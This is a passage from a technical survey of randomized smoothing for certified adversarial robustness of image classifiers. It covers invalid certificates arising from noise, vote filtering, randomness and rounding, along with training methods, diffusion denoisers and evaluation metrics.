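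The time per image fell from 9.8 to 0.7 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 10.8 seconds on ImageNet. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a single-board computer, it fell from 690.9 to 1.4 seconds with a compact network, a factor of 494.

Lin and colleagues say that the method preserves formal robustness guarantees, but their derivation doesn't support this. The radius theorem needs the network's real votes, but the confidence bound covers only the error from sampling the Dirichlet distribution, not the difference between that distribution and the real votes. They prove a bound on the error of the last conversion, from normal to Dirichlet, when the spread of the scores is small, but it contains an unspecified constant and is not used to compute the radius. They give no bound on the error of the linear step, which is accurate for small changes, whereas noise of σ = 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 picture has a length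 of about 28.

The results suggest that the error is very large. For networks trained without noise, CERTIFY with real noisy copies at σ = 0.5 found that the correct label had more than half of the vote on 8.4% of CIFAR-10 images, while the new method reported such a majority on 85.4%. With 100,000 copies, CERTIFY detects any label whose true share is much above 50.5%, so the formula seems to have wrongly given the correct label a majority on roughly three quarters of the images. At radius 1.0 the figures are 0% and 75.2%. The new method therefore gives a fast estimate of robustness with no known error bound, and its reported certified accuracies are not comparable with those of CERTIFY.

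### Guarantees that hold on average

Another way to reduce computation is to give an explicitly weaker guarantee. CERTIFY's guarantee is *pointwise*, meaning that it holds for each input, including one an attacker has chosen, and only the noise is random. A *marginal* guarantee limits the error rate over many inputs but not the probability of error on any particular one.

Park and colleagues train a copy of the base classifier to predict, from the clean image, what share of the noisy votes the top label would get. They compare its predictions with real votes on a held-out set of images and subtract a safety margin large enough to correct most of the overestimates. Certifying a new image then takes a single run of the trained copy. On CIFAR-10, this method certified 70.3% of images with the correct label at a radius above zero, compared with 70.9% for CERTIFY using 10,000 noisy copies of each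 image.

In this comparison, both methods had a failure probability of 25%, where the usual value is 0.1%. The guarantee also assumes that new images come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. Images altered by an attacker don't, so the guarantee doesn't cover the copy's answers on the images a defence is meant to handle. The copy saves enough work to make up for generating its training data and training it only after 50,000 to 100,000 images when compared with CERTIFY, and after about 200,000 when compared with methods that stop early.

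In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) deal with altered inputs directly. Their proxy certificate adds noise to the image once, runs the network and approves the prediction if its score exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, they take a few hundred unlabelled clean images and run an ordinary certificate on each. Only images that fail this certificate can be falsely approved, so they choose the lowest threshold at which the proxy rarely approves those images.

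Using a single noisy copy also limits what an attacker can do. As with a vote, moving the image by r can raise an approval rate of t to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(t) + r/σ). To keep false approvals under attack below 5% at σ = 0.5, the calibration target for the rate without an attack is therefore 2.7% at a radius of 0.14 and 0.4% at 0.5. At 0.75 the target is below 0.1%, which would take more than 1,000 calibration images to establish even if the proxy made no mistakes on them.

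On ImageNet with a 50-layer network and a radius of 0.14, the results were:

| Method | Share of images approved | Approved and correct | Network runs per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary certificate | 70.1% | 56.1% | 2,000 |
| Proxy alone | 56.1% | 48.5% | 51 |

The proxy uses one run to approve or reject an image and the other 50 to choose the label by majority vote. At a radius of 0.5, it approved only 29.0% of images, compared with 54.7% for the ordinary certificate. The proxy can also serve as a filter, so that the ordinary certificate is run only on the images the proxy rejects. At a radius of 0.14, this combination approved 72.4% of images and needed 829 runs on average, but its guarantee is still marginal.

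The method guarantees that, on average, at most 5% of all inputs are both approved and wrong, meaning that an attack has changed their label. This average is over future inputs, the choice of calibration images and the noise. If the proxy approves 56% of inputs, up to 9% of its approvals could be false without violating the guarantee, although the measured rate was well below the limit. The errors can also all fall in one rare class. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest using the method where a known error rate is tolerable, such as auditing a large dataset or deciding which inputs deserve the full certificate. The guarantee assumes an attacker who can alter each image within the radius but cannot choose which images arrive. An attacker who can keep submitting the kind of image the proxy gets wrong can push the error rate far above 5%.

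## What must hold for the guarantee to be valid?

The failure probability α covers bad luck in drawing the noisy copies, and nothing else. The radius theorem also has premises, and if one of them is false, the reported radius can be wrong however many copies the certifier draws. The proof assumes that:

- the noise has the same distribution at the original image and at every altered one;
- every noisy copy counts as a vote;
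- the noise is random, Gaussian and unpredictable to the attacker;
- the computer adds the noise exactly, as if it worked with real numbers.

Published methods have broken several of these premises, sometimes without their designers noticing.

### The same noise everywhere

One noise level rarely suits every image. An image far from a decision boundary reaches the cap on the radius, which only a larger σ or more noisy copies can raise. An image close to a boundary may get the wrong label because the noise moves too many copies across it. In *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020) therefore search for the σ that gives each image the largest radius. Without retraining, this raised the best certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 40.1% to 47.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 49.0% to 53.6% on ImageNet.

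The theorem compares noisy copies of x with noisy copies of x + v, and it assumes that the noise has the same σ in both cases. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) states that the predictions for x and x + v must come from the same smoothed classifier with the same noise distribution. A classifier that searches for a new σ when it receives x + v doesn't meet this condition.

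Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021) give a two-dimensional counterexample in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*. The base classifier returns label 1 inside a disc of radius 1 around the origin and label 0 everywhere else. At a point 50 units from the origin, label 0 wins nearly every vote at any noise level, so the search keeps raising σ. At σ = 20 the formula gives a radius of about 77, which covers the origin. But at the origin, a search that starts from σ = 0.25 lowers σ further and the classifier returns label 1, so the certificate is false.

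When the input has many coordinates, a much smaller difference in σ is enough to change the vote. The noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 27.7 at σ = 0.5, with a standard deviation of only 0.35. At σ = 0.475 the typical length is 26.3. If a base classifier returns A for noisy copies more than 26.9 away from x and B for closer ones, A gets about 99% of the vote at σ = 0.5 but only about 4% at σ = 0.475 for the same image.

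The half-space is the worst classifier only when the noise levels at x and at the neighbouring point are equal. When they differ, the squared distances in the density ratio no longer cancel, and the worst classifier separates the inside of a ball from the outside. Súkeník and colleagues use this to calculate how much the noise level σ can vary. If A has 99% of the vote at x and σ at the neighbouring point is below 96.1% of its value at x, no certificate is possible for a CIFAR-10 picture, even at distance zero. The limit is 92.4% for handwritten digits and 99.5% for ImageNet. The levels must be even closer to certify a useful distance.

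They also derive a valid radius for noise levels that change slowly enough. The user sets a maximum rate at which σ can grow or shrink with distance, and the certifier checks the worst case at both extremes. For the same vote and σ at x, this radius is never larger than the standard one, so the method can improve on it only by choosing a better σ for each image. In the experiments, σ rose with an image's average distance from its 20 nearest training images, by at most 1% or 2% per unit of distance. On CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits, this certified more images than constant noise at σ = 0.12 and 0.25, but generally fewer at 0.5. The gains came mostly from making the drop at the maximum radius less sudden. Plain accuracy didn't change significantly. The method was too numerically unstable to use on ImageNet.

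Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge the fault in a later version of their paper and fix it by having the classifier store every image it has certified, together with the image's label and certified ball. A new image that falls inside a stored ball gets that ball's label. If a new ball would overlap a stored one with a different label, the classifier trims the new ball. No such overlap occurred in their tests, so the fix did not change the reported radii.

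The memory stops the classifier from contradicting its own earlier certificates, but Súkeník and colleagues object that the guarantee then has little to do with smoothing. An image's label can depend on which images came before it, which gives an attacker something new to manipulate. Two phones with the same network but separate memories can assign different labels inside a ball that one of them has certified. With a memory, an ordinary network with almost no noise could also attach a radius of 4 or 5 to all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, because the images are too far apart for the balls to overlap. Such a scheme doesn't need the standard radius formula. The memory must also last as long as the certificates, since a restart erases the guarantee.

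A cleaner solution is to let σ vary between images but keep it constant within each certified ball. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) proves that the standard certificate remains valid under this condition. A designer can divide the input space into regions with one noise level each, or use a deterministic verifier to show that the rule for choosing σ gives the same value everywhere in the ball. Adaptive Randomized Smoothing instead adapts only to a noisy first observation of the input and counts that observation against the privacy budget.

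### Counting every vote

It is a mistake to discard the base classifier's low-confidence answers and then put the winner's share of the remaining votes into the radius formula. Discarding them seems sensible because some noisy copies are so degraded that the classifier is close to guessing, and it usually raises the winner's share.

The proof limits how fast the probability that a noisy copy falls in a fixed region can change as the image moves. The copies that pass the filter and get label A form such a region. But the share of A among the copies that pass is the probability of that region divided by the probability of passing, which also changes as the image moves. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, show the consequence in an example with one coordinate and σ = 1. The filter keeps a copy only if the base classifier's confidence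 is above 0.9, which happens below −1, where the label is 0, and above 1, where the label is 1.

From x = −0.1, 18.4% of the noisy copies land in the left region and 13.6% in the right one. Label 0 therefore has 57.6% of the counted votes, and the formula gives a radius of 0.19. But the two labels tie at 0 by symmetry, and label 1 wins at 0.01, which is only 0.11 from x.

The repair is to divide by all the noisy copies, including the discarded ones. The usual formula then applies to these joint probabilities:

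r = ½ · (Φ⁻¹(0.184) − Φ⁻¹(0.136)) = ½ · (−0.9 + 1.1) = 0.1,

which is exactly the distance to the boundary. The predicted label doesn't change, because dividing both counts by the same number leaves their order as it was, and the repair needs no extra runs of the network. It can shrink the radius a good deal. If a filter at σ = 0.5 discards half of the copies and A wins 90% of the rest, the faulty calculation gives 0.64. With 45% of all copies for A and 5% for the runner-up, the valid radius is 0.38.

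No smaller correction works for every filter. Khilji and colleagues prove that the share among the kept votes does not by itself guarantee any positive radius. Suppose the filter in the example kept only copies below −23 or above 23. A point 0.1 from the boundary would then have 99% of the kept votes, and the formula would give it a radius of 2.33. Almost no copies would survive this filter, but the share alone doesn't show that.

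If the filter keeps a convex region, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points, the share among the kept votes still gives a valid radius. The confidence filter in the example fails this condition because it keeps two separate pieces.

Khilji and colleagues also examined the released image classifier of AuditVotes, a published defence that filters votes by confidence. At σ = 0.25 and a confidence threshold of 0.9, the filter kept about half of the noisy copies of CIFAR-10 images. The results at radius 0.5 were:

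| Calculation | Share of images certified with the correct label |
|---|---|
| Share among kept votes (not valid) | 60.07% |
| Joint probabilities, same filter | 32.02% |
| Ordinary smoothing, no filter | 39.17% |

So the filter seemed to add 21 points but actually subtracted 7. Khilji and colleagues also showed that false radii occur in practice. Among 128 images chosen without looking at the model's output, they found 12 whose label changed within the reported radius, and they confirmed each change with fresh samples.

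The older bound based on Rényi divergence is valid for the kept votes if the filter provably never lets the kept noise spread more widely than the original noise, in any direction and around any image. On 2,000 pictures from CIFAR-10.2, a newer test set, this approach certified 892 images correctly at radius 0.2, compared with 725 using joint probabilities. Ordinary smoothing, without the filter, still did better, with 948.

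### Unpredictable noise

The 0.1% failure probability assumes that the noise is independent of the image. An attacker who could predict the noise could choose an image whose noisy copies give a misleading vote. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, 2023) shows that a poor or tampered random-number generator can make a certifier overstate robustness, and that NIST's suggested randomness tests can miss the tampering.

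Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, point out that a certifier can draw 100,000 noise patterns once and reuse them for every image in a fixed test set. Each certificate has the same failure probability as before, but the failures are no longer independent, so one unlucky set of patterns could invalidate many certificates at once.

The base classifier may be random, but its output must not depend on earlier calls. Voráček and Hein give the example of a classifier that returns label 0 for its first million calls and label 1 from then on. A certifier that stopped before the switch would report a large radius for label 0, even though the classifier would return label 1 on every later call.

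### Rounding

A computer stores most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. In the common single-precision format, neighbouring numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.00000006 apart, while those near 0.001 are about 500 times closer together. After each addition, the computer rounds the result to a number it can store.

These errors can reveal where a noisy value came from, even though they are tiny next to noise of σ = 0.5. Suppose a pixel has the value 210/255, or about 0.82, and the noise brings it down to about 0.001. The pixel value and the noise both lie on the coarse grid, so their sum does too. A black pixel, with value 0, can produce any of the finer values near 0.001. A noisy value near 0.001 that isn't on the coarse grid therefore can't have come from 0.82.

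The proof depends on how much the two clouds of noise overlap. With real numbers, both clouds can reach every point, but with rounded numbers the overlap can almost vanish. Voráček and Hein estimate that a typical CIFAR-10 picture can be changed, by at most 2 brightness steps in any value, into another picture such that a noisy copy of one has about a 2 in 10 million chance of also being a possible noisy copy of the other. The radius theorem is supposed to hold for every base classifier, including those that respond to the final digits.

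In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) had already reported label changes inside certified radii, which they attributed to rounding. They tested several kinds of certificate. For randomised smoothing, they reported such changes for up to 21.11% of certified images, on a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

Voráček and Hein could not reproduce the result for smoothing. They suggest two reasons. Jin and colleagues seem to have judged the label of an altered image by a simple majority of the sampled votes, without checking that the majority was large enough to rule out chance. They also tried many altered images, which made it more likely that at least one would get a wrong majority by chance. The original figures fit this explanation, since the highest success rate fell from 21.11% with 100 votes to 4.79% with 10,000. More votes reduce sampling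 error but not rounding error. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how their success rate relates to the failure probability that smoothing allows.

Their results for linear classifiers don't have this weakness, because those certificates involve no sampling. They propose a remedy, interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range certain to contain the true value. The certificate then reports the lower end of the radius's range. On random linear classifiers, this cut the attack's success rate to zero. Subtracting a small safety margin from the radius isn't enough in general, because rounding errors grow with the number of operations.

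Voráček and Hein demonstrate the fault in smoothing itself with a classifier built for the purpose. It takes a single number and returns label 1 if that number could be a rounded noisy copy of 210/255. At 210/255, every noisy copy gets label 1, and with σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies the usual procedure certifies a radius of 1.9, or 1.26 with a simpler, looser confidence bound. But at 0, only 0.82 away, label 1 gets 46% of the vote and loses. They also merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two and built an image classifier for them. The usual procedure certifies this classifier at radius 3 on all of the first 1,000 test images, but every one of those images has an adversarial example within a distance of 1.

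Both classifiers were built deliberately, and Voráček and Hein found no sign that ordinary networks behave this way. They worry that a dishonest vendor could supply a model that produces excellent but false certificates on a known test set and behaves like a normal network on all other inputs.

The available bounds on how much a deep network can magnify a small error are between 10³⁰ and 10¹³⁰, so tracking the rounding errors through the network is not a practical way to close the gap. Voráček and Hein avoid the errors instead. They round each noisy value to one of the 256 brightness values used in image files before the network receives it. The rounding counts as part of the base classifier, so the theorem still applies. A noisy pixel now has a finite list of possible values, and the certifier can calculate the probability of each one to any precision. It then draws a random 64-bit whole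 number and looks up the corresponding value in a table. It never adds floating-point noise to a pixel, and the only remaining assumption about randomness is a supply of fair coin tosses.

On the one-number example, this procedure certifies a radius of 0.6, which no longer reaches the point at 0.82. For ordinary networks, it changes certified accuracy very little, by at most 0.4 percentage points from the usual method in the main comparison on CIFAR-10. Certifying an image took 9.82 seconds with the usual method, 9.87 seconds with this procedure when it reused noise across images, and 31.7 seconds when it drew new noise for each image.

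Privacy researchers had found a similar problem a decade earlier. In 2012 Ilya Mironov showed that the lowest digits of the Laplace mechanism's output can reveal the data it is meant to protect. In the hospital example, some published values might be possible if the true count is 121 but not if it is 120. An observer who saw one of these values would know that Anna's record was in the database, whatever the value of ε. Mironov's attack also relied on the way standard software generates Laplace noise, so the two faults are not identical. But both come from outputs that only one of two neighbouring inputs can produce. In smoothing, the base classifier, rather than an observer, can detect those outputs. Privacy software such as OpenDP has since adopted mechanisms that account for rounding.

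### What a deployer can check

Someone with access to the certifier's code can check the noise level and the vote count. The noise level σ should be constant or follow a rule with its own proof, and the total in the confidence bound should equal the number of noisy copies drawn. They can also check whether the base classifier keeps state between calls and whether the noise comes from an exact table or from ordinary floating-point routines.

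Randomness is harder to check, because no finite set of tests can prove that a generator is unpredictable. Voráček and Hein recommend a cryptographically secure generator, which should produce output that no efficient test can distinguish from true randomness. A deployer can confirm which generator the software uses, but has to trust the generator's design and the hardware that supplies its starting value.

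Someone who receives only labels and radii can't confirm that these conditions hold. False certificates don't look suspicious. The AuditVotes calculation produced better figures than the valid one, and the rounding fault barely changes the figures for ordinary networks. A large fresh sample at a nearby image can expose a false radius, but it can't prove that a radius is valid.

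## How much accuracy does smoothing cost?

The radius formula holds for any classifier, but it certifies an image only if most of the noisy copies get the same label, and noise makes images harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues measured the result on ImageNet in 2019, with a separately trained 50-layer network for each noise level. The columns with a radius give certified accuracy:

| Noise level σ | No attack | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
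|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 19% | 12% |

For a guarantee at radius 0.5, σ = 0.25 works best. The classifier labels 67% of unattacked images correctly and certifies 49% at that radius. A guarantee at radius 3 needs σ = 1, at which the classifier labels only 44% of unattacked images correctly and certifies 12%.

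The zeros appear because sampling caps the radius at about 3.8σ with 100,000 noisy copies. The numbers in the first column fall because noise destroys the information that separates one label from another.

Suppose an image with label A has neighbours with label B at distance 2, one in each of n perpendicular directions, and the base classifier gives every noisy copy the label of the nearest image. Without smoothing, an attacker has to move the image by 1 to change its label. With a single neighbour, the boundary is flat, so smoothing at σ = 0.5 certifies the full distance of 1. With ten neighbours, a copy keeps label A only if the noise stays below 1 in all ten directions, so A's vote drops from 97.7% to 79.4% and the certified radius falls to 0.41. With a hundred neighbours, A gets only 10% of the vote and the smoothed classifier gets the image wrong. Halving the noise to σ = 0.25 would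 raise A's vote to 99.7%, with a certified radius of 0.68.

So a larger σ helps images that have plenty of room around them and hurts those with rivals on many sides.

### Why an ordinary classifier fails under noise

As with PixelDP, a base classifier has to train with noise to certify much in practice. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) smoothed a 50-layer network trained only on clean ImageNet photographs. It classified 12% of images correctly and certified 4% at radius 0.5. The same architecture trained with noise certified 52% at that radius. On CIFAR-10, a smoothed network trained on clean images was right 10% of the time, no better than guessing.

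Cohen and colleagues attribute this to the length of the noise vector, which is about 194 for an ImageNet picture at σ = 0.5. Noise this large puts noisy photographs in a region of the input space practically separate from clean ones, so training on clean photographs teaches the network nothing about the noisy region.

The simplest remedy is Gaussian augmentation, which adds fresh noise to each training image and keeps the correct label. All the figures in the ImageNet table above include it. The label given to a noisy copy changes abruptly when the network's scores cross, so training can't follow the gradient of the probability that the label is right. It can use a smooth approximation to that probability instead. Cohen and colleagues show that lowering the ordinary training loss on noisy images raises a lower bound on the logarithm of this approximation, which tends to increase the share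 of noisy copies labelled correctly. Certified accuracy falls when the noise levels in training and certification differ, and too little noise in training seems to do more harm than too much.

### Training for a more lopsided vote

Gaussian augmentation rewards the network for each noisy copy separately. A large radius needs near-unanimity, and later methods train for that more directly.

SmoothAdv, from 2019, applies adversarial training to the smoothed classifier. For each training image, it searches for a small change that misleads the smoothed classifier, then trains the base classifier on the changed image. MACER, from 2020, uses no attacks. It trains the classifier partly to maximise the certified radius, using a differentiable approximation because the real radius depends on counting votes.

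Consistency training, also from 2020, adds a penalty to the loss. If f(x + noise) is the list of label scores for one noisy copy and f̂ is the average of these lists over the noise, the penalty is

λ · E[KL(f̂ ‖ f(x + noise))] + η · H(f̂).

The KL divergence measures how far one copy's scores are from the average, and E averages it over the noise. The entropy H is high when the average is spread over many labels. Lowering both makes the scores more similar across copies and concentrates them on a single label. The weights λ and η set how much these two terms count relative to getting the label right.

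Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, put these methods and two later ones side by side. SmoothMix trains on blends of clean and adversarial images, and CAT-RS uses different losses for easy and hard images. The average certified radius in the last column counts misclassified images as zero. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5 the results were:

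| Training | No attack | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% | 0.562 |
| MACER | 64.7% | 49.5% | 34.0% | 19.2% | 0.680 |
| SmoothAdv | 65.3% | 49.9% | 33.7% | 19.5% | 0.684 |
| Consistency | 64.1% | 50.3% | 35.9% | 22.6% | 0.716 |
| SmoothMix | 60.6% | 49.3% | 37.6% | 26.4% | 0.738 |
| CAT-RS | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% | 0.757 |

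At radius 1.5, the best of these methods certifies almost three times as many images as Gaussian augmentation. All of them are 3 to 8 points less accurate on ordinary images, so to some extent they trade accuracy without an attack for certified accuracy at larger radii. This trade isn't always necessary. On ImageNet at σ = 1, CAT-RS and Gaussian augmentation were equally accurate without an attack (43.6%), but CAT-RS raised certified accuracy at radius 3 from 12.2% to 20.2%.

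### Removing the noise first

Another remedy leaves the classifier unchanged and puts a denoiser, a network trained to remove the Gaussian noise, in front of it. The denoiser and the classifier together count as the base classifier, so the existing proof of the certificate still applies.

Salman and colleagues trained a separate denoiser for each noise level. The denoisers worked better when trained to make the classifier give the denoised image the same label as the clean one than when trained to reproduce the clean image. With label-matching denoisers, certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 rose from 4% to 33%, still well below the 52% of a network trained with noise. When they had no access to the classifier's internals and trained the denoiser using substitute networks, they reached 31%. They also applied the method to commercial image-recognition services from Google, Amazon and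 others.

Better denoisers arrived from image generation. A diffusion model generates pictures by starting from pure noise and removing it in steps, and to learn this it trains on images with Gaussian noise at many different levels. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, took a published diffusion model and a published classifier and trained neither. The only work was to match the two conventions for noise. At each step of its schedule, a diffusion model expects an image multiplied by √a plus noise of variance 1 − a. They therefore pick the step at which

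σ² = (1 − a)/a,

multiply the noisy copy by √a, run the diffusion model once and classify its best estimate of the clean image.

Running the denoiser through all its steps gives sharper images but lower accuracy. Carlini and colleagues suspect that the extra steps only lose information about the original image, and that the denoiser in effect does part of the classification when it fills in the missing detail.

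The combination certified 71.1% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, 14 points above the previous best, and 54.3% at radius 1.0. The advantage disappears at large radii. At radius 3, the combination certified 13.1%, while the best noise-trained method in the comparison certified 23.4%.

### Is it the denoiser or the classifier?

Carlini and colleagues changed several things at once. Their ImageNet classifier had 305 million parameters and extra training data, and it reached 88.6% on clean images, far more than the networks it was competing with. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, ran the same method with the older 110-layer network that Cohen and colleagues had used on CIFAR-10, which makes it possible to separate the two. The certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 are:

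| Base classifier | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110-layer network, Gaussian augmentation (2019) | 61% | 43% | 32% | 22% |
| Diffusion denoiser, same network, not fine-tuned | 61.4% | 45.2% | 30.6% | 23.0% |
| Diffusion denoiser, same network, fine-tuned | 69.6% | 57.0% | 48.8% | 42.8% |
| Diffusion denoiser, large transformer, fine-tuned (2022) | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |
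| Diffusion denoiser, 110-layer network, trained on worst-case noise (2025) | 69.6% | 62.8% | 54.6% | 46.6% |

With the old network and no fine-tuning, the diffusion model does about as well as plain Gaussian augmentation did in 2019. Most of the progress on CIFAR-10 therefore seems to come from stronger classifiers and from fine-tuning them on denoised images. A stronger classifier doesn't help everywhere, since the small fine-tuned network is ahead of the transformer at radius 1.0. (The three rows from Hedayatnia and colleagues use 500 test images, so differences of a few points may be chance.)

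Fine-tuning helps because the denoiser makes mistakes. If it predicts the noise imperfectly, the image it returns is

x + σ · (true noise − predicted noise),

with both noises scaled to standard deviation 1. The errors grow with σ, and at high noise the result can look like something the classifier never saw in training. Ordinary fine-tuning shows the classifier typical errors. Hedayatnia and colleagues look for bad ones. They draw noise at random, adjust it by a gradient step so that the denoised image becomes harder to classify, and train on that image. Certification still uses ordinary random noise, so the guarantee is unaffected.

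On ImageNet they report certified accuracy of 74% at radius 0.5, 64% at 1.0, 40% at 2.0 and 29% at 3.0, with 79% accuracy on unattacked images at σ = 0.5. They certified only 100 images, so the margin of error is about 9 points either way. The 3-point lead over Carlini and colleagues at radius 0.5 is well within that margin, but the lead at radius 3.0, 29% against 13.1%, exceeds it.

### Letting the noise vary

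Choosing σ separately for each image also eases the trade-off. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* does this with two smoothed models. The first picks σ from a short list, and the second classifies the image at that noise level. The chosen σ stays the same within some distance of the image, and the label stays the same within another. The certified radius is the smaller of these two distances.

On ImageNet, the fine-tuned version compares as follows with a single noise level and no fine-tuning:

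| Noise | No attack | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Chosen for each image | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

Choosing σ for each image certifies more images at radius 2.0 than a fixed σ = 0.5, but up to 4.4 percentage points fewer at smaller radii. Compared with a fixed σ = 1.0, it certifies more images at radii up to 1.5 and fewer at radius 2.0. It is not the best method at any radius in the table. The results are weaker on CIFAR-10, where a fixed σ = 0.5 without fine-tuning certified 49.5% of images at radius 0.5, against 45.3% for the fine-tuned two-model version.

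The trade-off remains because the first model is itself a smoothed classifier. It has to predict which noise level suits an image using copies with at least as much noise as the largest level on the list. When it can't do this reliably, its certified radius is small, which limits the final radius.

### Certificates that need no sampling

The main alternative for ℓ2 changes is a Lipschitz network, whose layers limit how fast its scores can change. If no score can change by more than L per unit of distance, the gap between the top two scores shrinks by at most 2L per unit, so the gap divided by 2L is a certified radius. Computing this radius takes a single run of the network, and the guarantee has no failure probability.

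Zargarbashi and colleagues compared their ImageNet results with those of a 2023 Lipschitz network, which needs no sampling. At the small radius of 0.14, the network certified 35.0% of images with the correct label, while ordinary smoothing certified 56.1%. The comparison is rough because the architectures differ and Lipschitz networks may have improved since. Still, diffusion-denoised smoothing certified 71.1% in 2022 at more than three times that radius.

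Limiting the scores restricts what a network can learn. Cohen and colleagues saw a similar effect in 2019 with a different sampling-free method, where training left many of the network's filters at zero. With the same small architecture, smoothing did better at all but the smallest radii.

*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller gap. A Lipschitz network called LOT certifies 50.9% of ImageNet at radius 0.5, and the paper's own hybrid of Lipschitz layers and internal noise certifies 55.6%. These figures are hard to trust. The same table lists 16.2% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 1.5 for Adaptive Randomized Smoothing with σ = 0.25. That radius is six times σ, and certifying it at the usual failure probability of 0.001 would take about 7 billion unanimous votes per image.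 The table also lists the Lipschitz networks at two noise levels, although their certificates use no noise.

### What the average radius hides

Many papers on training for smoothing rank methods by average certified radius. Sun and colleagues surveyed the main conferences from 2020 to 2024 and found ten papers that customised the model and claimed a record. Seven based the claim on this average alone, without an improvement at every radius.

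They object that the average radius gives nearly all its weight to easy images. With 100,000 noisy copies, raising the correct label's share of the vote from 99% to 99.9% adds about as much to an image's radius as raising it from zero to 76%. An image whose correct label has less than half of the vote contributes nothing, so a small improvement that leaves it below half doesn't raise the average. Even a classifier that always gives the same answer has an average radius that grows without limit as the number of noisy copies increases.

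The ranking can even flip with the sampling budget. Take two labels that are equally common and σ = 1. One classifier ignores the image and always gives the first label. The other gives the correct label to 90% of the noisy copies of every image. The average radii are:

| Noisy copies | Always the same label | Right on 90% of copies |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

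Above 200 copies the useless classifier stays ahead for good.

To test whether the measure had influenced research in the field, Sun and colleagues tried to raise it by neglecting hard images. They changed Gaussian augmentation in three ways. They discarded images with low votes partway through training, showed the network the easiest remaining images more often, and replaced random noise with noise that an attack had adjusted to cause errors. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, this gave an average radius of 0.760, just above CAT-RS's, while accuracy on unattacked images fell to 59.3%.

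The experiment shows that the average is easy to raise in this way. It is less clear that neglecting hard images causes the drop in ordinary accuracy. At σ = 0.25, discarding hard images by itself left ordinary accuracy almost unchanged (81.2% instead of 81.3%) and raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 50.0% to 53.7%. The adjusted noise by itself lowered ordinary accuracy to 76.7%. Discarding alone lowered ordinary accuracy by much only at σ = 1, where the drop was 4.7 points.

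Sun and colleagues accept that newer training methods have brought progress at large radii. They recommend reporting the best certified accuracy across all noise levels at each radius, or the whole distribution of p_A when sampling budgets differ.

### Shrinking regions and unequal classes

Certified accuracy at a fixed radius is also an average over images and classes. On CIFAR-10, 50% could mean that half the images in every class are certified, or all the images in five classes and none in the other five. One reason to expect uneven losses across classes is that smoothing changes the size of the region each label occupies.

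Suppose the base classifier gives label A inside a ball of radius 30 in the space of CIFAR-10 images and label B everywhere else. Noise moves most noisy copies of an image away from the ball's centre, because far more directions lead away from it than towards it. Smoothing therefore shrinks the region labelled A and gives the lost space to B. The region's radius falls to about 26.6 at σ = 0.25 and about 11.5 at σ = 0.5, and slightly above σ = 0.54 the smoothed classifier never returns A. A class whose images form a compact cluster inside another class's region therefore loses more than the class around it.

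*Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) works this out for two shapes of region. For a bounded region, the certified radius at the centre rises with σ, then falls to zero as the region disappears, and its maximum is lower when the input has more coordinates. For a cone, the radius falls to zero at a smaller σ when the cone is narrower. In the paper's experiments, the average certified radius stopped growing between σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.

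The networks that Sun and colleagues trained with Gaussian augmentation follow the same pattern. Their average certified radius on CIFAR-10 is 0.486 at σ = 0.25, 0.562 at σ = 0.5 and 0.534 at σ = 1. With CAT-RS training, the average still rises between σ = 0.5 and σ = 1, from 0.757 to 0.815. A network trained at a new noise level learns new regions, so training can delay the shrinkage that a fixed base classifier would undergo.

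### How much better models can still recover

In 2019, the smoothed ImageNet classifiers correctly classified 67%, 57% and 44% of unattacked images at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues got 82.8%, 77.1% and 60.0% with the diffusion denoiser and the larger classifier. The better models raised accuracy by 16 to 20 points at every noise level, but increasing σ from 0.25 to 1 still lowered accuracy by about 23 points, as it had in 2019.

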